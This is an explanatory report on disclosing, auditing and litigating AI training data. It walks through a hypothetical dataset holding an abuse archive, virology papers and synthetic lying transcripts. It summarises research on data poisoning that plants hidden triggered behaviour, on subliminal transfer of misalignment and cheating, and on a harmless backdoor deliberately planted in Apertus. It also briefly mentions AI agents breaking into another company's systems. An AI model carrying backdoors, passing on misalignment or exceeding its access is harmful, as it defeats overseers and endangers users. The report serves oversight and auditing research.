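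A single datasheet can't describe trillions of words in much detail. *Training Data Transparency in AI*, a 2023 post from Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, points to a better practice used for the Pile, an open text collection with a separate datasheet for each major component. A developer that did the same for the test mixture would have to write a datasheet specifically for the forum archive.

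### Model cards and system cards

A model card describes the finished model instead of the data. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) suggests one or two pages on the model's intended uses and its test results for different groups of people. Its template has a section on training data, but the paper warns that this "may not be possible to provide in practice". If the data is proprietary or under a confidentiality agreement, the paper asks only for basic details, such as how groups are distributed in the data.

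The template also has prompts about ethics. One is about whether the model uses sensitive data, such as protected classes. Another is about what the developer did during development to reduce risks, and a developer could mention A or C there if it regards them as safety measures.

One of the paper's two sample cards covers the toxicity classifier from Perspective API, the service that Li and colleagues used to score their models. The card describes the training data as proprietary but names Wikipedia and the New York Times as sources of the comments, states that crowdworkers labelled each one as toxic or not, and defines "toxic". Readers can learn where the deliberately collected abuse came from, how it was labelled and what it was for without seeing any of it. This was probably easy to disclose because people expect a toxicity detector to need toxic examples, whereas the developer of a general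 chatbot would have more to explain.

Large developers now publish system cards, which are longer than model cards and also cover the safeguards around a model. The developers decide what to include, and they give far more detail about safety tests than about data. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote little about the training data beyond calling it diverse and filtered, which would be equally true of the test mixture.

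### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, graded 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main general-purpose model. Each company could earn one point on each of 100 indicators. Twenty indicators concern training data, and none of them concerns harmful content. Some could still expose part of the test mixture:

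| What the company must disclose | What a reader might learn |
|---|---|
| Its five largest public datasets | Almost certainly not A, which is too small |
| Its five largest sources of licensed data | The publisher of B, if it is among the five |
| Its five largest sources of synthetic data, and the main purpose of each | That C exists, perhaps only as "safety" data |
| The purpose of each method of processing data | Why the company filters, but not necessarily what it exempts |
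| The mix of subjects in the data | "Forums" and "science" |
| Enough detail for an outsider to replicate the data | All three batches |

Few companies earned the last point or most of the others. Five indicators cover basic properties of the data, such as its size and its mix of languages and subjects. Companies averaged 15% on these, and eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, scored zero. On the 12 indicators about how companies acquire data, Google scored 33%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8% and xAI zero. IBM scored 100% on both groups. It was also the only company to name its sources of licensed data, so the other 12 companies' disclosures would not have revealed a purchase like batch B.

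The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index's 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of that fall may be because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators and made others stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

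The scores are for models from 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since published summaries under EU law, but the AI Accountability Lab gave those summaries middling grades, which suggests that disclosure has improved only a little.

### Developers that publish their data

The Index covers only companies, so it leaves out two of the most open developers. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, makes the Olmo models, and a group of Swiss universities makes Apertus. Both describe how they filter toxic text in enough detail for outsiders to judge the filters.

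*Dolma* (2024) describes the three trillion tokens assembled for the first Olmo models. The developers used a public set of labelled comments to train two small classifiers, one to detect hate and one to detect obscene abuse. They ran both on every sentence from the web crawl and deleted any sentence that scored above a threshold. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text, and one of 0.0004 removed 29.1% to 34.9%.

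Models trained with the stricter threshold generally did better on tests of ability. The developers still chose the looser threshold of 0.4, because their filters for quality, toxicity and duplicates caught mostly different text, and strict versions of all three would have left too little. A reader can tell from this that the developers did not include the remaining abuse deliberately. They knew a stricter filter would remove more of it, but they kept the text for its quantity. Neither the EU's template nor California's list requires a developer to report any of this.

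Dolma also contains 80 billion tokens from the discussion site Reddit. The developers excluded 26,123 forums that were banned or sexually explicit, and published the list. If they had kept a notorious forum in the dataset, a reader could have noticed that it was missing from the list, but not learned why.

A toxicity figure means little unless the developer also names the tool used to measure it. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) measured the same web collection, C4, in two ways. A list of words flagged 0.01% of its documents as toxic, while a classifier flagged 5.75%. The word list flagged so few because C4's creators had already filtered it by keyword. The most toxic collection in the study, as measured by the word list, was made up of academic papers.

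The developers of Apertus released their classifiers along with the model. *Apertus* (2025) reports that they removed the 5% of web documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. This relative threshold removes the same share of documents from each language, however abusive its web pages are overall.

The details also show that the developers exempted code, mathematics and two collections of educational web pages from the filter, reasoning that earlier selection had already cleaned them. Their data tables show that all the English web text in the first of five training stages came from one of those exempt collections. Someone who read only that Apertus removes the most toxic 5% would probably assume that the filter covered the English text.

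### A deliberate inclusion, openly declared

Apertus's developers also planted misleading text in the training data. They wrote documents containing false facts about Pokémon, 50 for each fact. They also wrote 50 conversations, each used twice, in which a meaningless string of characters prompts the assistant to answer an English question in German. They wanted to test whether behaviour planted during pretraining survives post-training, and chose harmless behaviour in case it did.

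The paper gives the reason, the number of examples and the stages of training, and the developers also published the examples. Readers would need much the same facts about batch C. Publishing the trigger was safe because it can only make the model speak German.

### Could a reader reconstruct the test mixture?

Outsiders do use what developers publish. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) draws on Olmo 2's public documents to describe the sources and filters behind the models, and notes that the largest one went through its pretraining mix one and a half times. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) analysed a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data that preserved the balance of sources, along with three complete post-training datasets.

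A 1% sample of the test mixture, drawn in the same way, would contain about 50 million tokens of batch A, and the source labels would make the archive easy to find. For batch C, the published post-training data would be more useful. One of the Olmo 3 datasets has 260,000 preference pairs, and anyone can see which answer in each pair the model was trained to prefer. If the developer of the test mixture had also used its lying transcripts in preference pairs, a reader could see whether the model was trained to prefer or reject them.

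The licence and the risk of misuse may rule out publishing batch B, but the developer could still state its source, size and number of repeats, as the developers of Soofi S did for their licensed press archive.

Even if a developer published its full dataset, readers would have to guess why it included particular data. Readers know the purpose of the text planted in Apertus's training data only because the developers documented it.

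### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel, trained a model on abuse and told everyone. University of Pittsburgh's *Automated Trolling*, a teaching case, explains that he took a public language model and trained it further on a public dataset of more than 134 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Li and colleagues later used posts from the same board. Kilcher then let bots running his model, GPT-4chan, post on the board about 30,000 times, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*

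Kilcher documented the model better than most companies document theirs. His release included the trained model, the code to run it, test results and a model card, according to The Gradient. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, at first decided to keep it. One reason its chief executive, Clément Delangue, gave was that the card and Kilcher's video "clearly warned about the limitations and problems", as quoted by the AI Incident Database. The company had also switched off the feature that let visitors try the model on its site.

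In the discussion on Hugging Face's *ykilcher/gpt-4chan* page, one critic proposed screening applicants, as the owners of some medical datasets do. Kilcher replied by asking for a concrete harm that his model made possible but an ordinary model, or a list of swear words, did not. AI researchers condemned the project, including in an open letter, and Delangue called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". Hugging Face restricted access and then disabled it, but users had already downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*.

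Kilcher was open about training GPT-4chan on 4chan posts. People disagreed about whether he should have trained it, deployed it on a forum and offered it for download. Li and colleagues were just as open about training on 4chan, but they used their models for experiments on suppressing abuse. A disclosure rule would not have stopped GPT-4chan, since Kilcher would have complied with it. A ban on training with 4chan posts would have stopped both GPT-4chan and Li and colleagues' research.

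Kilcher's openness also failed to reach the people most directly affected. *The Strange Saga of GPT-4chan* reports that while the bots were posting, the board's users were trying to work out who or what the prolific new poster was. A model card informs people who download a model, but not people who encounter it in a conversation.

Developers still disagree about access. frzr-labs gives access to *Yotsuba*, its remake of GPT-4chan, only to researchers and safety teams it approves one by one. v2ray posted another 4chan model, *GPT4chan-8B*, on the same website and named its dataset just as openly, but licensed the model for almost any use.

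### Why the largest developers disclose least

The big AI companies used to publish more about their training data. Google released the full method for building its C4 dataset in 2019, and Google and DeepMind provided datasheets for large models in 2021 and 2022. In 2023, Google described PaLM 2's training data in a single sentence, according to Hugging Face. Meta cut its description of its training data to a paragraph after a collection of books it had used came up in a copyright lawsuit.

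Hugging Face attributes the silence to competition, fear of lawsuits and the work that good documentation takes. Openness also attracts criticism. Kilcher faced condemnation after naming his source, but a company that quietly mixed the same posts into a commercial model would probably have avoided it. The Stanford researchers could count the illegal links in LAION-5B because LAION had published them, and outsiders could not have checked an equally bad private dataset in the same way.

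Some customers can push companies to disclose more. The three highest scorers in the Index (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses, which probably ask more questions than people who use a free chatbot. These results suggest that this kind of transparency suits firms that sell to businesses, although one company refused to take part on the grounds that it doesn't.

The voluntary documents therefore add little to what the public knows about the most widely used models. Regulators can use them mainly as evidence of what is practical. Dolma and Apertus make it hard for a company to argue that it can't state a filter's threshold, its exemptions or the purpose of a small batch of text. A company has a better argument against publishing the data itself, because commercial training sets include licensed and private material that these two projects largely avoided.

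Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly send information to private recipients instead of the public. Private disclosure suits the titles of the papers in batch B, but it is harder to justify withholding from the public that a developer added an archive of abuse, or why.

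## Whether a disclosure can be checked

Suppose the developer of the test mixture published a long description of its data that left out A, B and C. Someone with access only to the finished model would have little chance of noticing the omission. An auditor inside the company would have a better chance, but would still find it easier to confirm that the developer used the declared data than to find hidden data.

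### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. In the simplest version, the tester measures the model's loss on, say, a forum post. Training lowers a model's loss on the text it learns from, so a low loss suggests that the post was in the data. But a post made of stock phrases would have a low loss even in a model that hadn't trained on it. Stronger methods compare the developer's model with reference models that the tester trains, some on data that includes the post and some on data that doesn't. If the developer's model has a loss typical of the reference models that trained on the post, it probably trained on the post too.

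Membership inference attacks, which try to detect whether a given text was in a model's training data, work poorly on language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) tested existing methods on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that most barely beat guessing. One reason is that a model is trained on each text only a few times, among a vast number of others, so a single text leaves little trace.

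In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to find out whether stronger methods would do better. They measured success by the chance that the test ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. With 128 reference models, the test scored 0.699 on a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 on one with about a billion. Scores for sizes in between went up and down, but none reached 0.7 under normal training conditions. Some earlier papers reported about 0.8, but they compared texts from before the model's training cut-off with newer ones, which a test can tell apart by age.

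Repetition makes the test more accurate. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half of its data instead of once on all of it, the score rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Batch B, which the model saw several times, should therefore be easier to detect than a collection it saw once. But an outsider couldn't use this method on a large commercial model, because it requires training many models of a similar size. The tester also needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't show.

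It is also unclear what counts as being in the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the data may overlap heavily with one inside it, while a lightly edited copy may no longer match the original. People quote and repost forum messages, and the abstract of a virology paper may appear on dozens of websites. Shen and colleagues note that models can sometimes complete a passage exactly without having trained on it, so even a word-for-word copy in a model's output doesn't prove that the passage was in the training data.

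Testing a whole collection is more promising than testing one document. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) combines evidence from many documents into a single verdict and limits false alarms to a known rate. At a score of 0.553, the verdict on one post is little better than chance. But if an auditor tested 1,000 posts from the archive and 1,000 similar posts that the model had never seen, the gap between the two average scores would be about four times its standard error, which would rarely happen by chance. This rough calculation assumes that the scores are independent and follow a bell curve.

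But the auditor has to find those similar unseen posts. If they came from a different year or a calmer part of the forum, the gap might reflect that difference instead. For batch B, the auditor would need copies of the licensed papers, which the publisher could supply. Nobody outside the company has the transcripts in batch C, so no outside auditor could run the test on them.

A positive result for A wouldn't show intent either, since the posts might have come from an ordinary web crawl.

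The developer could also tamper with the test. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a developer that passes off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Using 1,500 small classifiers, they found that auditors mainly needed access to the models' internal layers to catch the switch, and that extra queries were a poor substitute.

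### Looking for data that nobody declared

Shen and colleagues distinguish between checking whether a developer used the data it disclosed and checking whether it disclosed all the data it used. A checker can work through the developer's list to confirm that the data was used, but has to guess what is missing from the list. Hash matching can find known images of child abuse because someone already has a copy of each image, but no one has a copy of everything a developer might want to hide.

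A suspicious outsider might think to test for a notorious forum archive like A, because there are a limited number of them, but nothing would prompt anyone to look for C.

An auditor with the full dataset could search it without knowing exactly what to look for, perhaps by checking the largest sources or reading what a classifier flags. Two lines of research show how both searches could miss harmful data.

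Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The number needed stayed nearly constant, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In the largest model, the documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

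That is about 420,000 tokens. The EU's threshold for naming a public dataset in the test mixture is 240 billion, more than half a million times as many. A random sample of 10,000 passages from the mixture would almost certainly miss the malicious documents. The hidden behaviour in these models was writing gibberish after a certain phrase, and the largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens, far fewer than the test mixture contains. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned existing chat models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger phrase, and again the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share. The results mean that a small share of the data can't be treated as proof of a small effect, though they don't show that 250 abusive posts would make a model abusive.

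### When harmless-looking data passes on a trait

The second line of research concerns content. Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment. A model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any output that referred to the trait. After fine-tuning on the numbers, a copy of the same model chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often. Misaligned models passed on their misalignment in the same way.

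Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love dolphins and then to rephrase sentences about unrelated subjects. An AI judge removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A second copy of the model, trained on the remaining paraphrases, preferred dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on neutral paraphrases. The effect was almost as large when the original sentences insulted dolphins. But it was strong for only two of the five animals they tried.

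Other researchers have found that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied open-weight models fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. The trait stopped passing between models when the researchers trained all the weights instead. It also usually disappeared when the background instructions in the test differed from those in training. The researchers couldn't check OpenAI's models in the same way because the company doesn't say how its fine-tuning service works.

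*Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a tendency to cheat on tasks and a hidden trigger can also pass between models this way, but it too reports that the effect is sensitive to the set-up. It would therefore be a mistake to suspect every synthetic dataset, though an inspector can't prove one harmless just by reading it.

Gisler and colleagues suggest tracing where the data came from and testing the model that wrote it. For batch C, the auditor would want to know which AI wrote the transcripts and what instructions it received, as well as whether the transcripts are labeled correctly. The EU's public summary already names the AI, so the auditor can start there.

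### Records that the developer can't rewrite

Because it is hard to work out a model's training data afterwards, the developer could commit to a dataset before training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) argues for this because membership inference can't reliably confirm or refute the use of a specific record. The developer would compute a hash of each document, combine these into one hash for the whole dataset, and file it with a regulator. The regulator would learn nothing about the contents, but if a dispute arose years later, the developer couldn't swap in a cleaner dataset, because its hash wouldn't match.

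*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a running record of the training process that the developer can add to but not change. A checker could then ask whether a particular document was in the data, though what they can establish depends on their access. Someone with the data and the model can check the training data itself. Someone with only the weights can check that particular test questions were left out, and someone who can only send prompts can check neither.

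Such a record would let an auditor confirm that the developer trained on the archive in batch A, and when. It could also show how many times the model trained on each paper in batch B, provided the developer logs every repeat. It would be most useful for batch C. If the developer later claimed that every lying transcript had carried a "bad behaviour" marker, an auditor could hash the marked version and check whether it matched the record.

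Computing hashes takes little compute compared with training. But the developer writes the record, so it could log only the documents it is willing to declare and secretly train on others. The regulator therefore also needs evidence that the record matches the data used to train the model.

### Proving what went into training

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a set of tests for this. The developer gives a trusted checker its data, its code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The checker then does three things:

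1. It confirms that the developer shuffled the data in an order calculated from the data's own hashes. Changing one character of one document would change the entire order, which makes a false history hard to construct.
2. It tests whether each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the documents that supposedly came just before it. Models briefly remember what they have just seen, so a checkpoint that lacks this pattern is suspicious.
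3. It retrains the model over a few short stretches and compares the resulting weights with the developer's.

When the checker sampled 1% of the data, the first two tests added about 1.3% to the computing cost of training, or $1.3 million on a $100 million training run. Retraining costs extra, and the checker needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run.

The second test is good at catching a developer that claims to have used data it didn't use. It can't detect *extra* data, because the checker doesn't have the extra documents to test, but retraining can. In an experiment with GPT-2, Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code equal to 5% of the data in one stretch of training. The weights changed by a suspicious amount over that stretch, and repeating the stretch without the code gave a visibly different model.

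Batch A is 0.05% of the test mixture. If the developer spread it evenly through training, its share of each stretch would be a hundredth of the share in that experiment, and Choi and colleagues warn that their method doesn't cover small additions. The undeclared repeats of B would be just as hard to spot. If the collection has 2 billion tokens and the developer declares only one of three passes, the undeclared part is 0.04% of the mixture. Concentrating C in a short stretch late in pretraining would make it easier to catch, but only if the stretch contained enough of it. The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own data during training, so it would also miss any cheating the model learned there.

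The developer also has to show the checker everything. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a secret dataset produced a secret model, but computing the proof takes far too long in practice. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run above would take about six months, even if each step took no longer to prove for a language model.

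Liang and colleagues instead prove how the finished model performs. The auditor chooses the test only after the developer has locked in the weights, so the developer can't tune the model to pass it. Their prototype took 131 seconds to prove the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model, but it has not yet run the complete proof as a single system.

This would reveal nothing about whether A, B or C was in the training data. But for A, the most useful facts were the toxicity scores of the base and finished models, and a developer could prove both scores this way without handing over either model. The developer would also have to provide evidence that the finished model was trained from that base model.

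### Searching the data on the developer's premises

A simpler option is for the developer and the regulator to agree on a classifier, run it over the whole training set on the developer's computers, and release only the totals. Running a classifier with 100 million parameters would take roughly one five-thousandth of the computing power needed to train a 170-billion-parameter model on the test mixture. A larger and more accurate classifier would need more, but the auditor could run it on a sample.

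How the results are reported matters as much as the classifier. Batch A would hardly change a toxicity score for the whole mixture, because the ordinary web text probably contains at least thirty times as much abuse, but the archive would stand out in a table that scored each source separately. For Batch B, the classifier would have to sort documents by subject, and the developer would have to supply the repeat counts. Batch C is the hardest to search for, since a lie often looks like any other sentence. Goyal and colleagues report that existing lie detectors tend to fail when the lie can't be identified from the transcript alone. An auditor could search for the "bad behaviour" marker, but only if they knew it existed.

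If the two sides don't trust each other, they can use a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's operator can't see into. As *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains, the enclave produces a signed report of exactly which software it is running, and each side releases its data only if the report matches the software it agreed to. Both sides must be able to inspect that software first, because a hidden program inside the enclave could copy the data out.

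Such an arrangement would let the regulator search for a secret list of dangerous papers without showing the developer the list or seeing the developer's other data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), a paper on the non-profit OpenMined's work, notes that governments could use enclaves to test models with data they keep secret for national security. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried OpenMined's software, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

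An AI could eventually do the reading as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that systems that inspect sensitive data and report only a conclusion that is safe to share were one to four years away. Such a system could read the instructions used to generate batch C and report whether they called for lies to imitate or lies to avoid.

An enclave can prove that the agreed classifier ran on the data the developer supplied, but not that the developer supplied all the training data. A search of this kind therefore also needs the earlier hashes and some evidence that the model trained on nothing else.

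### How much auditors get to see

Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of audit for the most advanced AI companies. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level of assurance | Access to training data | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | None, only the company's statements about its training | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| Moderate | Parts of it | $1 million or more | Problems in the parts they didn't see |
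| High | All of it, with detailed records of training | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| Very high | All of it, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Unknown methods of evasion |

At the lowest level, auditors would learn about batches A, B and C only if the company chose to mention them. At the next level, auditors would see parts of the data, but if the developer picked those parts, it could easily offer three clean sources. Only the top two levels would give auditors a good chance of finding all three batches. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought one of those levels was very difficult and the other not yet feasible.

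Access to the training data can make a large difference to what auditors find. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams of auditors tried to find a hidden objective in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, while a team that could only prompt the model did not.

Recent practice is closer to the bottom of the table. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the two sides had agreed on seven questions in advance, that the researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. If a serious security incident led to an investigation this narrow, a regulator can't count on companies to volunteer their training data for a routine check.

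The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word, as Charnock and Casper (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They propose three standard levels of access, which cover both how much information evaluators receive and how they can use the model. A rule on harmful data could similarly state that auditors must be able to choose their own samples from the full list of sources.

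### Asking the people who were there

A developer's files can show that it exempted an archive from its toxicity filter, but they may not record why. An auditor can ask the people who made the decision.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how inspectors might interview staff under a treaty between countries. The interviews would have an agreed scope, so that the questions didn't expose unrelated secrets. Staff might reveal a violation by accident or contradict each other. But a well-prepared employee can lie, and the paper notes that interviews would be much more reliable with better lie detection than now exists.

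The same paper suggests helping whistleblowers by letting employees confidentially read some of what their employer has told the inspectors, so that they can spot false statements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as feasible within a year, much sooner than most technical checks. Brundage and colleagues' highest level of audit would add cash rewards for people who reveal computing power that a company has hidden.

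Several kinds of people could help check a disclosure about the test mixture. An engineer would know about the filter exemption for A. The publisher of the papers in B would know about the licence, but probably not about the extra weight. Whoever wrote the instructions for C would know what the transcripts were meant to teach. Shen and colleagues expect regulators to depend partly on complaints from data workers and suppliers, because many facts about how a company obtained its data leave no trace in the model. But a regulator that relied only on complaints could miss a great deal, as US food agencies have with inaccurate nutrition labels.

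Small teams make this harder. If only four people knew about batch C, the company could quickly work out which of them had talked, and all four might have good reasons to keep quiet.

An employee also needs a false statement to report, and a summary describing batch A as "online discussions in English" is accurate. If the developer had to state that it exempted no abusive source from its toxicity filter, the engineer who added the archive would know that the statement was false.

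## What a record of deliberate inclusion does in court

If a developer writes "we added this archive on purpose" and someone later sues, the plaintiff can use the sentence to show that the developer knew what was in the data. The developer can also use it, together with test results, to show that it compared the alternatives and chose the safer one. A developer that can't predict how a court will read its records has a reason to write less, and American law gives it more reason than the EU's new product rules do.

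### Negligence, defective design and failure to warn

Americans injured by a product usually sue on three grounds, and the suits against chatbot companies use all of them. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a wrongful-death case in San Francisco, lists claims for defective design and failure to warn. Each claim appears twice, once as negligence and once as strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness.

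| Claim | What the injured person must show | What the record could add |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer took less care than a reasonable company would, and this caused the harm | What the developer knew, and how carefully it decided |
| Defective design | The design was unsafe, however careful the developer was | The design choice and the alternatives to it |
| Failure to warn | The developer knew or could have known of a danger and didn't warn users | When the developer knew |

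California has two tests for a defective design, which its supreme court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under one, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, the court weighs the design's risks against its benefits. Once the injured person has shown that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, which it will struggle to do if it never tested the design.

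Courts have not settled whether a chatbot counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed, but only where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. Choosing to train on an archive of abuse is a design decision, so a record of that choice could help a claimant turn a complaint about offensive words into one about design.

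A company's knowledge of a danger can also increase the damages. California juries may award punitive damages against a company that consciously disregarded people's safety. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), an appeals court upheld a $3.5 million award of this kind over the Pinto's fuel tank, partly because Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness and its managers had decided against inexpensive fixes.

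### One injury, with and without tests

Suppose a 16-year-old uses a homework app built on the model trained on the test mixture. During a long conversation about a history essay, the chatbot starts writing racial abuse in the style of a forum and tells him to hurt himself. A doctor later diagnoses depression. His family sues the developer and obtains a file recording that the developer added the archive in batch A "to make abusive language easier to suppress".

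In one version of the case, the file also contains tests. The developer trained the model with and without the archive and got results similar to Li and colleagues' results with DPO, which is a generous assumption for so small an archive. Post-training lowered the toxicity score from 46 to 13 for the model trained with the archive, and from 31 to 30 for the model trained without it.

The family's lawyers would stress the first pair of numbers. The developer knew that the archive made the base model more abusive and that users' safety depended entirely on the later training. It tested short prompts, although students have long conversations. It could have rewritten the posts, as Maini and colleagues did with harmful web pages. It never warned the company behind the homework app.

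The developer would stress the second pair of numbers and argue that a careful company would have included the archive, because the finished model would have been more abusive without it. The same numbers weaken the claim that the archive caused the boy's injury. But they are averages over thousands of prompts and don't show how the model behaves in a long conversation about history. The developer would have a reasonable defence against negligence, and some evidence to offer if the court weighed risks against benefits. The consumer-expectations test would be harder for it to meet, because nobody expects racial abuse from a homework app, whatever the developer's reasons were.

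In the other version, the developer ran no tests, and the file only cites Li and colleagues' paper. The family could then argue that the developer expected abusive posts to change the model and let children use it without checking how. The paper is a weak excuse for not testing, because its models were much smaller than the developer's, their share of 4chan data was much larger, and Li and colleagues advised developers to run their own experiments.

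The developer's best reply would be that nobody can show the archive led to these particular words, because it probably supplied only a small part of the abuse in the training data. In an American negligence case the family has to prove causation, so the developer benefits from never having made the comparison. The family could instead argue that the whole model was defective, but then the sentence about the archive would matter much less.

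The date of a record matters too. In American federal courts, a claimant can readily use a company's own statements against it, but a company relying on its own documents usually has to show that staff made them around the time of the events they describe, as a routine part of their work. Test logs from before the model's release would therefore help the developer more than an explanation it wrote after the family complained.

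### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. A 1985 law still covers earlier products, which should include GPT-6 Astra unless OpenAI substantially modifies it.

The new directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a user's device or on the company's servers, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's "composition", which could plausibly cover a model's training data. The injured person doesn't have to prove fault, so the developer's reasons for adding the archive matter less than in an American negligence case.

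The developer might argue that an abusive sentence is only information. According to the recitals to the European Union directive, information such as the content of an e-book is not a product. But the boy's family would rely on another passage in the recitals, under which a manufacturer remains liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, physical injury, "medically recognised damage to psychological health", and some losses of property and data. The boy's depression would qualify. A user whom the chatbot insulted but who suffered no such damage would have no claim under the directive, because discrimination alone doesn't count. That user could still have a claim under national fault-based liability laws.

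A person with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The conversation and the diagnosis would probably make the family's claim plausible, even if they didn't know about the archive. The court can also order the developer to compile information it holds but has never put together. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents.

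The directive also helps claimants with proof. A court must presume that a product is defective in any of these cases:

- the developer fails to hand over the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is *likely*. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, but needs evidence to do so. A developer that never compared its model with and without the archive would therefore be worse off than in the American case, where the lack of a comparison helped it.

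Leaving the archive out of the AI Act's public summary probably wouldn't trigger the presumption about safety rules, because the summary exists mainly to help people enforce copyright and other rights. A missing confidential file could more plausibly trigger it, because some of the file's contents concern the model's risks.

Telling the public about the archive would not protect the developer either. According to the recitals, a manufacturer can't escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Staying ignorant would not help. A developer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company knew. Li and colleagues have published their toxicity scores for untreated models, so a developer could hardly claim that the risk was undiscoverable. EU countries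 can also remove this defence for some types of product.

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the model in the example came from a university that gave it away, the family would have to sue the company that built it into a homework app. The AI Act exempts many open models from the confidential file, so the developer of a small non-commercial model could avoid both the duty to keep a record and liability for the result.

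The harm from batch B would probably come through a criminal who used the model's knowledge of virology. Under the directive, a third party's actions don't reduce the developer's liability for a defective product. The victims would still have to show that the model was defective, which would be difficult if a court accepts that the public expects a general-purpose model to know some virology.

### Do current lawsuits rely on training data?

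The main government suits against OpenAI concern what the company told users and what ChatGPT did. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, summarise the complaints that eight state attorneys general filed in October. The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety while its products encouraged violence, suicide and delusions. They raise data collection as a privacy issue, particularly for children. Iowa added a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

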